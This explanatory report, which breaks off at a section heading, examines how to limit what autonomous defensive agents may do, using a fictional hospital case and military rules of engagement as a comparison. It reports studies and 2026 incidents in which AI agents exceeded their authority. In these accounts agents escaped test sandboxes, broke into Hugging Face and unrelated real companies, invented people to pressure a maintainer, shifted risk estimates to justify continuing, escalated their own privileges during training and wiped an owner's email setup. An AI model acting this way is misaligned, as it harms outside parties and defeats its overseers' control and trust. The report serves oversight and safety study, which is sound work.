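# Limiting what autonomous defensive agents may do: cyber defence, fraud prevention and security

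## What defensive agents are and what a remit covers

A defensive agent is software that chooses and carries out protective actions without a person directing each step. Organisations use it, or plan to use it, against network intrusions, password theft and fraudulent payments. Unlike an ordinary alarm, which leaves the response to somebody else, a defensive agent decides whether and how to respond, usually on incomplete evidence and sometimes within seconds.

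Speed is the main reason for handing over that decision. Microsoft says ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, can encrypt an entire computing environment in under an hour. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in a 2023 report with the Alan Turing Institute that an agent loses its advantage if it must wait for human approval at every step. CSET also found no settled definition of autonomous cyber defence. Definitions differed on which tasks the agent takes on, where its boundary lies, how far it may act on its own decisions and what people still do.

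Those disagreements are largely about the agent's remit, meaning the systems, actions, conditions and period within which its owner has authorised it to act. How much a remit has to specify depends a good deal on the kind of agent.

### Agents trained in simulated networks

In reinforcement learning, a software agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. Trial and error on a live network during a break-in would be too risky, so researchers train these agents in simulators against a scripted attacker. The best-known simulators belong to the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions for automated defenders.

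According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), the network in the second challenge has only 13 computers, and the agent observes 52 bits, four for each machine. The agent can sleep, monitor, analyse, remove, restore or set a decoy, which gives 145 distinct actions when targets are included. *SoK* (2026), a review of pitfalls in this research, explains that removal can evict an attacker who has broken into a machine, but not one who has also gained higher privileges on it. In that case only a restore works, which returns the whole computer to an earlier clean state.

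Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, built an office-like network of eight machines running real software, with emulated staff browsing, copying files and querying databases. Every five seconds their agent receives, for each machine, the number of new alerts, whether the machine is up, whether any trap has fired, and the times of suspicious events. It can isolate a machine, reboot it, log it more closely, plant a decoy or wait. It never learns directly whether an attacker controls a machine. An administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks just like an intruder's reconnaissance, and a backup job can overlap with the attacker's session in the same log. Training penalises the agent both for the attacker's progress and for disrupting users, but combines the two into a single number, and the agent has to work out the trade-off itself. Against two scripted attackers,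 its losses after three days of training were about half those of two standard methods.

That is still an emulated network with no real users. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) know of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning, roughly the same situation CSET found in 2023. Their audit of the fourth CAGE challenge suggests why an operator might hesitate to use one. KEEP is one of the two defenders that other researchers compare their own with, yet by its own criterion only 45.6% of its restores were correct. A needless restore loses one point in the simulator, but on a hospital ward it would leave somebody without a working computer.

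(Automatic response itself is old news. Rice and colleagues note that fixed playbooks, which fire when they match a known pattern, already isolate or wipe machines in production with no person in the loop. A playbook does what its author wrote down, though, and hardly chooses anything.)

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) count the fixed list of actions as a weakness of these agents, since adding a new defensive action means altering the agent's architecture. The fixed list also makes an agent easier to limit. An agent whose only actions are isolate, reboot, monitor, deceive and wait cannot log in to another company's server.

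### Agents built on language models

Language-model agents have no short list of possible actions. They read alerts, sign-in records, emails and logs, form a hypothesis, call other software to test it, and use the results to decide what to do next. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep the context of an alert in memory and widen the search to related users, machines and network flows. An agent's possible actions depend on the tools its owner connects, and if one of those tools runs arbitrary code, nobody can list every possible action in advance.

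Most defensive agents in use do fairly modest things. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes an agent that searches up to about 100 megabytes of security data and returns findings with evidence for a human analyst. A companion agent judges whether alerts about phishing, stolen identities and cloud software are real. Its identity and cloud parts were in public preview in March 2026, while the phishing part has been on general release since November 2025. Microsoft says the phishing part resolves false positives (legitimate events wrongly treated as threats) itself and passes only malicious cases to people. If it mistakes a real attack for a false positive, the attack continues and no person is looking at it.

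Other products act on the threat. In 2023, Microsoft introduced a function that interrupts ransomware and email fraud in progress. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports on a generally available agent that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. (A SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems.) InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a group of agents working in the core network of a large telecoms operator, where average times to detect and respond fell by 40%.

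*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production for tasks such as incident response, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Dropzone AI, which sells such tools, ran the survey, and an autonomous investigation does not necessarily lead to autonomous action. Lazer and colleagues found that most deployments assist analysts, who remain in charge, and that people still approve irreversible steps. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a narrower pilot in government departments, in which models look for software flaws and human-run processes repair them. So as of late 2026, agents that investigate are common and agents that contain certain well-understood threats are on sale, but agents that can act without restrictions are rare.

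The two technologies can also be combined. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a language model advises a reinforcement-learning defender in the CAGE simulators. In the second challenge, the defender could use all 145 actions, but the researchers let the adviser suggest only three kinds: analyse, remove and restore.

### Systems that hold or refuse payments

A fraud system scores the risk of a payment before the money leaves the account, using factors such as the amount, the payee, the device and how unusual the payment is for the customer. It lets low-risk payments through and either blocks suspicious ones or holds them for a person to review. A false alarm can delay or block a legitimate payment, such as a customer's bill.

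PYMNTS's *Banks Narrow Fraud Technology Divide but Deliver Uneven Results* (2026) reports that smaller American banks and credit unions have adopted AI and behavioural analytics, with uneven effects on their losses. Such figures measure adoption and give little indication of how many banks let the technology refuse a payment without human review. Lazer and colleagues name regulation as the main constraint on autonomy in finance. But even a system that only flags payments has some influence on the outcome. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) notes that fraud teams can investigate only a limited number of payments before the money leaves. A payment the model ranks low will therefore probably go through unexamined.

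### A hospital and its supplier

Hospitals already use defensive agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that a phishing agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network in the United States more than 200 hours a month. The following example uses a fictional hospital, whose agent runs on a language model and has much broader duties.

The hospital has told the agent to keep patient records from leaving improperly. One night a ward computer starts sending records to a server owned by a supplier that processes the hospital's laboratory results. The connection is legitimate and has been in place for years, but the volume is far above normal. An attacker elsewhere may have hacked the supplier's server and be using it to extract the records, which would make the supplier a victim too. Or the supplier may be catching up on a backlog that nobody mentioned to the security team. The traffic looks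 the same from inside the hospital in either case.

The agent can respond by blocking the traffic, isolating the ward computer, revoking the supplier's access to the hospital's systems, logging in to the supplier's server with credentials the hospital has stored, or disabling that server.

### Mandate, remit, permission and ability

All five responses serve the agent's mandate, the protective goal it has been given. A mandate specifies what to protect, but not what the owner would accept in order to protect it. For example, CSET notes that an agent told to "keep malware off of all systems" could succeed by turning all of the systems off.

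The owner answers that in the remit. Suppose the hospital's policy lets the agent respond to a suspected theft of data by blocking outgoing traffic and isolating any computer that does not run clinical equipment. The agent may do this for one hour, after which a person must confirm. Three of the five responses then lie outside the remit, although each would serve the mandate. If the policy had instead authorised isolation without stating a purpose, the remit would also cover actions that do not serve the mandate to protect records, such as cutting off a nurse's computer because it was slow.

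An agent's permissions are what the hospital's access controls technically let its accounts do. Here the agent runs under an administrator's account because that was the quickest way to install it. The account can revoke any supplier's access, and it can open the password store containing the login that the hospital uses to deliver records to the supplier's server. Both permissions are wider than the agent's remit. In the radiology department, policy authorises the agent to isolate the office computers, but nobody gave its account access to that part of the network. If the agent tried to get that access itself, for example by borrowing another administrator's password, it would be attempting access escalation, which means obtaining permissions or credentials beyond those it was given.

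Ability is what the agent could do with its tools and skill, whether or not it is allowed to. A language-model agent that can write and run code might find a flaw in the supplier's server and get in without a password, so its ability exceeds its permissions. For a reinforcement-learning agent under the same administrator's account, permissions exceed ability, because most of what the account permits is not among the agent's actions. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) treats the action list as the definition of what such an agent can do, and recommends masking, which removes invalid actions from the agent's choices. A designer could also use masking to write part of a remit into the agent, for instance by masking isolation for the computers in intensive care. A general-purpose code tool has no comparable list of actions to mask.

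Overreach means any action outside the remit, whatever its motive or result. If the hospital's agent logs in to the supplier's server with the stored password, it has overreached, even though the password works and even if the login saves the records.

### The response ladder

Defensive actions form a rough ladder, from watching to disabling somebody else's machine.

| Rung | In the hospital | Can the hospital undo it? | Where the agent acts |
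| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Log the transfer in more detail | Nothing to undo | Hospital |
| Alert | Wake the security officer | Nothing to undo | Hospital |
| Block | Stop traffic to the supplier's server | Yes, in seconds, though late results stay late | Hospital |
| Isolate | Cut the ward computer off the network | Yes, but interrupted work may be lost | Hospital |
| Revoke access | Cancel the supplier's accounts and keys | Slowly, and with the supplier's help | Hospital |
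| Deceive | Plant fake records and watch who takes them | The records, yes; what the attacker learns, no | Hospital |
| Probe an outside system | Log in to the supplier's server and look around | No | Supplier |
| Disable an outside system | Shut the supplier's server down | Not by itself | Supplier |

Blocking traffic, isolating systems and suspending accounts are forms of containment, which limits an attack inside one's own systems. Mistakes are easier to tolerate here than with other defensive actions because the settings are as easy to restore as to change, though the consequences may be irreversible. If a doctor needed a potassium result during the ten minutes when traffic was blocked, unblocking it does not help that patient.

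Actions become harder to undo gradually, and partly within a single rung. An agent that has isolated the ward computer might then reboot it, which clears malicious code from memory but also closes whatever the staff had open. Wiping and reinstalling the machine destroys unsaved work and probably the evidence of what happened. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, a NATO research group's design for agents on military vehicles and drones, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) conceded that an agent's action might "break" a friendly computer or delete important data, but accepted the risk because the enemy's malware could get people killed. A hospital can make the same argument about some attacks, but it also has patients who depend on the computer the agent would wipe.

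Deception is hard to place on the ladder because it disrupts staff less than isolation does, yet it is an active countermeasure, a defensive action that affects the suspected attacker or a third party. Its effect also depends on who the attacker is. In Du and Kiekintveld's test network, one scripted attacker continued despite signs of a decoy, while the other withdrew from a machine at the first suspicious sign. The hospital can delete its fake records afterwards, but an intruder who noticed them will still know about them.

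Every action up to this point happens on the hospital's own equipment, though some affect others (the supplier will notice that its accounts have stopped working). Probing is the first action that reaches equipment the hospital doesn't own. The hospital received the stored password for delivering records, so using it to probe is a bigger step than it looks, even though the agent breaks nothing to get in. Entering or disrupting a suspected attacker's computer without its owner's permission is called hacking back, and here the computer belongs to a company that may have done nothing wrong.

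Designers have mostly confined defensive agents to the network they defend. CSET envisaged no agents that act beyond it. Kott and colleagues, writing for soldiers, were stricter and allowed destructive actions only on the computer where the agent runs. Policy may be moving the other way. The American cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt AI agents for network defence "and disruption", which Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets as including offensive disruption. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper about energy networks, warns that current rules lack safeguards for automated defensive measures whose effects may cross borders, fall on the wrong party or escalate a conflict.

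In the hospital's case, the wrong party could include other hospitals. The supplier probably processes their laboratory results on the same server, and the agent cannot tell from its own network how many hospitals that involves.

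## How a protective goal can lead an agent beyond its remit

The supplier's server probably holds logs that would settle whether somebody is stealing the hospital's records, and the hospital's agent has a password that opens it. An agent can use that password by pursuing its mandate a little further than its remit allows, without being malicious or broken. This can happen for four reasons. Extra access helps with almost any protective goal, and the word "threat" has no clear limit. The agent may also count losses to its owner while ignoring losses to everyone else, and it may assume it has permission to act on whatever it can reach.

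### More access helps almost any protective goal

To find out what the supplier is doing, the agent could use the supplier's logs, its staff's email, the administrator's password for radiology and a copy of all network traffic leaving the building. The list would hardly change if the mandate were to stop ransomware or catch a dishonest clerk. Agents with very different goals have reason to acquire the same means, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Protection is an especially awkward case because so much of it consists of monitoring, and there is no obvious point at which an agent can see enough.

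*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily language models take access they don't need. It uses 648 tasks that an agent could finish within its authority, each with a shortcut outside it. In one example, the agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs, but it could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. No attacker or instruction pushes it to. The models that completed more than 90% of the tasks exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting unnecessary data.

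Models overstep at different rates partly because some do less overall. The most restrained of the 13 models overstepped in 3% of runs but completed only 27% of the tasks. Models that complete similar shares of the tasks can still differ, however. Two Qwen models each completed about 92%, but the larger overstepped in 43% of runs and the smaller in 61%.

These rates apply to tasks that tempt agents to overstep, since the researchers kept a task only if agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. Human reviewers found a workable compliant route in only 70% of a small sample of tasks, so some of the overstepping may have been hard to avoid. However, for 86% of the tasks, at least one run by one of eight models finished the work without overstepping. None of the tasks involved defensive work, and a defensive agent might well do worse. An email assistant would find it hard to justify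 reading a manager's mailbox, but an agent hunting a data thief might really find evidence there.

Training can strengthen an agent's habit of probing for ways around its limits. In one OpenAI training run, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full control of the machine, used that to give itself the same control, and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind a model that later broke into another company's systems.

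Owners often grant the extra access themselves. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and five agencies from four other countries wrote guidance on AI agents. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to avoid friction and reviews that access only once, at installation. The hospital did much the same when it installed its agent under an administrator's account. The agencies advise organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks, which would rule out much of what the hospital wants from its agent.

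### "Threat" has no natural edge

The agent can come to treat more and more things as threats, with each extension reasonable given the one before. The ward computer sending the records looks like a threat, and so does the server receiving them. If an attacker controls that server, the supplier's other customers may be compromised too, which makes their connections to the hospital suspect. A nurse who shares a password makes theft easier, as does an administrator who takes the agent offline for maintenance. Because intruders often switch off security software, the agent may have trouble telling maintenance from an attack in the logs.

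The same thing happens with everyday categories such as junk. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which four coding agents received a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Three of them deleted an old settings file that held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Whether a file is junk depends on what its owner still needs it for, and the agents could have asked the owner before deleting it.

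The best evidence on agents with a protective task comes from *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), which tested four language models as defenders against simulated break-ins. An attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen login, moves to other machines and tries to extract data. The defender has 15 steps, in which it reads logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. Each model played 40 episodes.

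GPT-5.2 contained something in every episode, on average at the fourth step, and in 82.5% of episodes it contained at least one innocent target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step. It acted in 62.5% of episodes and contained an innocent target in 45%. Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 fell in between. When they acted, all four models identified the real threat, but they then contained other things as well. They had looked at trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. Because detection worked, Barnes locates the problem "in restraint".

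Barnes had planted misleading instructions in the evidence, as a real attacker might, so manipulation accounts for some of the errors. The prompt also listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

In Barnes's scoring system, a correct containment earned one point and a wrong one lost half a point, up to a cap, while letting the attacker continue carried no direct penalty. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.07 and Sonnet 4.5 only 2.37, although GPT-5.2 harmed innocent machines or users in nearly twice as many episodes. Barnes acknowledges that a model can score well by trying everything. Training a defender on that score alone would teach it to see threats where there are none.

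An agent can wrongly contain a machine without exceeding its remit. Barnes's defenders, for example, had authority to isolate machines but used it badly. But many remits depend on the agent's own judgement, so an agent can widen its remit just by becoming more suspicious. The hospital's policy allows isolation in response to a suspected theft of data. Read literally, it permits an agent that suspects every computer to isolate every one that does not run clinical equipment.

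### Losses to outsiders may count for nothing

Even an agent that judges threats perfectly can do great harm if it fails to count some of the people who would be hurt. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose the hospital's agent is deciding whether to disable the supplier's server. Disabling it saves the hospital $1,000,000 if, as suspected, an attacker is using the server to extract records, and saves nothing if the suspicion is wrong. Either way, disabling it costs the hospital $5,000 because its laboratory results arrive late, and costs outsiders $400,000 because the supplier has to stop work and other hospitals get no results.

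Call the probability that the suspicion is right *p*. An agent that counts only the hospital's losses disables the server when

1,000,000 × *p* > 5,000, so when *p* is above 0.5%.

An agent that counts everybody's losses disables it when

1,000,000 × *p* > 405,000, so when *p* is above 40.5%.

At a suspicion of 10%, for example, the hospital expects to gain $95,000 from disabling the server, but the expected loss to everyone combined, including the hospital, is $305,000. Better detection doesn't solve this, because an agent that ignores the costs to outsiders will still disable servers at 1% suspicion, even if its probabilities are exactly right. At that level, it will be wrong 99 times out of 100.

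The calculation so far compares disabling the server only with doing nothing, which makes disabling it look better than it is. The hospital can also block its own outgoing traffic. Suppose this would avert $950,000 of the loss. Disabling the server as well would then avert at most another $50,000, and an agent that counts everybody's losses would never do it, even if it were certain the server was hostile. An agent that counts only the hospital's losses would still disable the server if it thought the probability that the server was hostile was above 10%.

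One could tell the agent to count harm to outsiders. It would then have to estimate the $400,000, but from inside the hospital it cannot see how many other hospitals use the server. People have the same difficulty, but an agent that leaves out whatever it cannot see will put the figure at zero. The reinforcement-learning defenders described earlier have a similar problem, because an agent cannot learn to spare outsiders in a simulator that contains none.

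An agent can harm others without going beyond its assigned work. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes a simulated security team in which two agents, each responsible for one incident, compete for a single escalation slot. Either agent can delay the other by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, without ever touching the other's case.

### What it can reach, it treats as permitted

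Permissions nearly always allow more than an assignment requires. An organisation grants permissions by role and changes them slowly, but it may assign new work every hour. As Kanchi puts it, an engineer with access to live systems who restarts another team's service uninvited has made an unauthorised change, even though nothing stopped it. Human organisations close this gap with custom and review, while an agent relies on whatever guidance its instructions and training provide.

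Instructions also leave gaps. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) contrasts the precise boundaries of ordinary access control with the ambiguous natural-language requests that give language-model agents their authority. Like this report's definition of overreach, it counts exceeding that authority as a breach even if no harm follows.

Kanchi tested what makes an agent use a permission that its assignment excludes. Two agents each prepared a software release on a shared system, with written instructions that each was responsible for its own. Each could technically cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied whether the agents' reward depended on beating each other, whether the list of possible actions included actions on the other agent's jobs, and whether it stated what those actions would achieve. Kanchi ran each combination 52 times with each of three models.

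When the list left out the other agent's jobs, no agent interfered with them in any of the 624 runs, although the tool to do so was always available. When the list included those jobs, stated the payoff and came with a competitive reward, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. Two newer Claude models did not interfere in any of 100 episodes. They mostly said this was because interfering would harm the other agent, not because it was outside their assignment, so it is unclear whether they would still hold back if overreach looked harmless.

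A defender's pay does not normally depend on a colleague's failure, so these rates don't transfer to a hospital, but the effect of the list might. Security software often shows a menu of responses beside an alert. If that menu includes "revoke supplier" with a note that it will stop the transfer, the designer has recreated much of Kanchi's experiment.

Stating the boundary in advance does not always keep an agent within it. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes people using a language model to help with penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. One participant asked the model to test the connection to two authorised parts of a network. It found a third, which the agreed scope excluded, and tested that too. In another session, the model proposed an out-of-scope network as a possible direction, and the participant selected it. The model later identified the network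 as missing from the original scope, but continued because the participant had approved it. These were attacking tasks, but a defensive agent could obtain permission in much the same way by proposing a response to a tired security officer at night.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, three organisations published accounts of agents that acted against real outsiders during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta reported something similar. In every case below, the testers had told the agents to attack something and had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

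OpenAI's case was the largest. Its agents were being tested on whether they could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service and went looking for the test answers, which they expected to find at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Using credentials that other people had left exposed and further flaws, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, with some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

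OpenAI attributes this to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages the agents left for one another. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents had also learned in training that cheating could be rewarded.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, intentionally gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure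 the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The 10 runs are not independent lapses, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left in public.

AISI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to their persistence at a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by leaving the intended scope, but agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed. Open internet access made this behaviour possible, and nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test. AISI also had not told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet against them, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. AISI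 cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents, all in exercises where Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. No prompt stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look.

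Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its fictional target without success. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name, noted in its reasoning that the website was real, and broke in. Three other runs of the exercise also led to break-ins at that company. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. When an internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule, the model searched neighbouring addresses and broke into an unrelated company, but stopped once it recognised the company as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine.

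Anthropic first wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had acted under the false belief that "all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope", and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised this view in a longer assessment in September, concluding that the models had also read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about harm.

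### What changed the agents' behaviour

The September assessment contains the most useful experiments on why an agent exceeds its remit. Anthropic's researchers used a method they call resampling. They cut off the record of an incident just before a harmful step, edited what the model could see, and had the model continue from that point many times. If an edit makes the model take the harmful step less often, the edited information probably mattered to its choice.

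For Opus 4.7, the researchers separately added evidence that the company was real and evidence that Claude had no permission to attack it.

| What the researchers added | Acted against the real company | Went beyond reading data or pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system denying access | 23% | 2% |
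| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 already treated it as real. The model assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the website from the exercise network. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that it had none. Yet in replays of the key moments, it raised ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

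Mythos 5's behaviour was more troubling. Just before it committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued at about the same rate. Telling it plainly that a particular connection led to a live machine on the public internet did stop it from publishing by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

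The researchers also reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. A defensive agent told its remit at the start of a night shift could presumably become less likely to keep to it in the same way by the time an attack is several hours old.

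An agent that weighs outsiders' losses by their probability can do so correctly only if its estimates are reliable. In another exchange, Mythos 5 was asked how likely it was that its target was real third-party infrastructure, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead in that case, it changed the estimate to suit its plan, lowering it to 1% or 2%.

The research model was easier to stop. In the original run, it had no option to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When it was given that option in replays, it ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

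All of these replays begin partway through an attack, so the model's earlier misbehaviour may have made it more likely to continue. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses of the computers under attack. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

### How much of this applies to defenders

AISI's agents had been instructed to break into something, so its 10 runs in 122 cannot show how often a hospital's agent would break into a supplier's server. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to conduct an attack. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran its models with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. Some of the agents also said that their surroundings were simulated, which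 a defender on a working hospital network would have less reason to conclude. Newer Claude models behaved better in Anthropic's replications, but still took some harmful actions.

Several of the circumstances that led the agents astray do, however, have close equivalents in defence. A defender's instructions can just as easily omit a statement of scope. A defender can also face an impossible task. Suppose the hospital's agent blocks the transfer only after half the records have gone. Its mandate was to keep records from leaving improperly, and no action within its remit will bring them back. The agent then has only the supplier's server left to try, much as Opus 4.7 had only the real company.

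The Opus 4.7 experiments probably apply best to defensive agents, since they concern an agent that recognised its target as real and believed it was authorised. A defender that logs in to a supplier with a stored password would be in the same position. It would also have a better excuse than the agents in the exercises, which were looking for a hidden piece of text, because it could be protecting real patients whose records somebody may be stealing.

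Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* warns that if a government or company deliberately sends an agent against real targets and then loses control of it, the agent could damage the wrong systems or the incident could escalate into a military confrontation.

### Overreach by agents with a protective task

Little is public about agents that overreached while actually protecting something. The summer's incident reports all concern attackers, and there appears to be no published case of a deployed defensive agent entering an outsider's computer without permission. Barnes's defenders worked in a simulator and could act only on the network they were defending. The six cyber agencies that wrote the ASD's ACSC guidance illustrate the danger with an invented agent that has to keep systems running and disables their security updates to avoid restarts. (Models that report suspected fraud on their own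 initiative raise a related problem, which belongs with fraud prevention.)

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small real case from a live laboratory, in which 20 researchers interacted freely with a group of agents for two weeks. One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to somebody else, to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" solution, and the researcher approved this twice. Ash then wiped its own local email setup and reported success. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall everything by hand.

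Ash was trying to protect a secret, but it destroyed something its owner needed and left the secret no safer. No hospital was at risk, and Ash had been prompted to act, though the person who approved the reset had no authority over the account. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have suggested changing the password. They compare its behaviour with research showing that people find it easier to harm others when they are convinced they are protecting something important.

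Few cases are known, perhaps partly because they are hard to notice. When an agent uses a permission it holds, the log shows an ordinary action by an authorised account, as Kanchi observes of agents that interfere with a colleague's work. A break-in leaves victims who may complain, though the two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected theirs. If the hospital's agent had used the stored password to look around the supplier's server, the supplier would have seen its customer log in, as it does every night.

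## Military rules for self-defence and automated defences

Armed forces have long had people protect things at short notice and on poor evidence, and have had to stop them from going too far. They do this mainly through rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes as official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. If a soldier's mandate is to protect a convoy, the rules of engagement are a large part of the soldier's remit.

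The main American rules are the Standing Rules of Engagement. According to Just Security, they date from 1994 and were last revised in 2005. Much of the text is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy in response to a freedom of information request. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, complained of "stupid rules of engagement" and suggested that they get in the way of winning.

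### When American forces may defend themselves

A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Either one justifies a response, so troops may respond before they are attacked. An imminent threat need not be immediate, and people at any level of command may judge whether a threat is imminent from the facts they have at the time.

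Necessity exists when the other side commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent, and it lasts only as long as that act or intent continues. A patrol may chase attackers who are still a threat, but it cannot claim self-defence against attackers who have given up. Proportionality allows enough force to respond decisively, but the nature, duration and scope of that force must not exceed what a decisive response requires. The response can be heavier than the attack. For example, a patrol boat under rifle fire may answer with a machine gun if that is needed to stop the shooting, but it may not then shell the harbour the attackers came from. If there is time, the troops should first warn the other side and let it withdraw.

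All this depends on somebody recognising hostile intent. The Standing Rules do not list every sign of it, and most of their examples are blacked out. The considerations for a commander before firing are still legible in the part on air operations, and most are innocent explanations. The aircraft may be civilian. Its crew may be lost, in distress or trying to defect, or hijackers may have taken control, in which case the people on board are victims, as the hospital's supplier may be.

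According to the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), many soldiers deploy with a dated and incomplete understanding of self-defence, partly because of imprecise definitions in the Standing Rules. Narrow definitions can also cause problems. Gaston (2017) notes that most European countries derive a soldier's right of self-defence from domestic law and define it narrowly, which can leave soldiers unable to respond to ambiguous or indirect threats, and one British soldier spoke of "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags".

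### Who may approve what

The Standing Rules leave urgent decisions with the people on the spot and reserve others for the top of government.

| Decision | Who may take it |
| --- | --- |
| Defend one's unit against a hostile act or hostile intent | The unit commander, and individual members unless the commander has restricted them |
| Judge whether an attack is imminent | Anyone, at any level |
| Defend designated foreign forces or foreign civilians | The President or the defence secretary |
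| Declare a group hostile, so that troops may attack its members on sight | Authorities specified in a classified appendix |
| Break into an information system as part of a battlefield deception | The defence secretary |

According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a handbook chapter for US Army lawyers, once a group is declared hostile, troops may attack its members because of who they are rather than what they are doing. Security teams do something similar when they load a list of known malicious addresses into a firewall. Both methods can misidentify a target, for example if a listed address has since passed to an innocent owner.

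The rules can also change for a particular mission. Senior officials can pre-authorise sensitive powers, which means approving a defined class of actions in advance. Subordinate commanders can only add restrictions, and they must report any they add to rules that the defence secretary approved. An organisation could likewise let an agent narrow its own remit during an incident but never widen it.

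American forces also work from opposite defaults abroad and at home. Abroad, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it has been restricted or reserved for higher approval. For most military work inside the United States, a commander needs the defence secretary's permission to use any weapon or tactic that the domestic rules don't already approve. A defensive agent with a general-purpose code tool and a list of forbidden actions is working under the default used abroad. The domestic default is better suited to a hospital's agent, because the hospital is full of people the agent must not harm.

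### Inside the network and outside it

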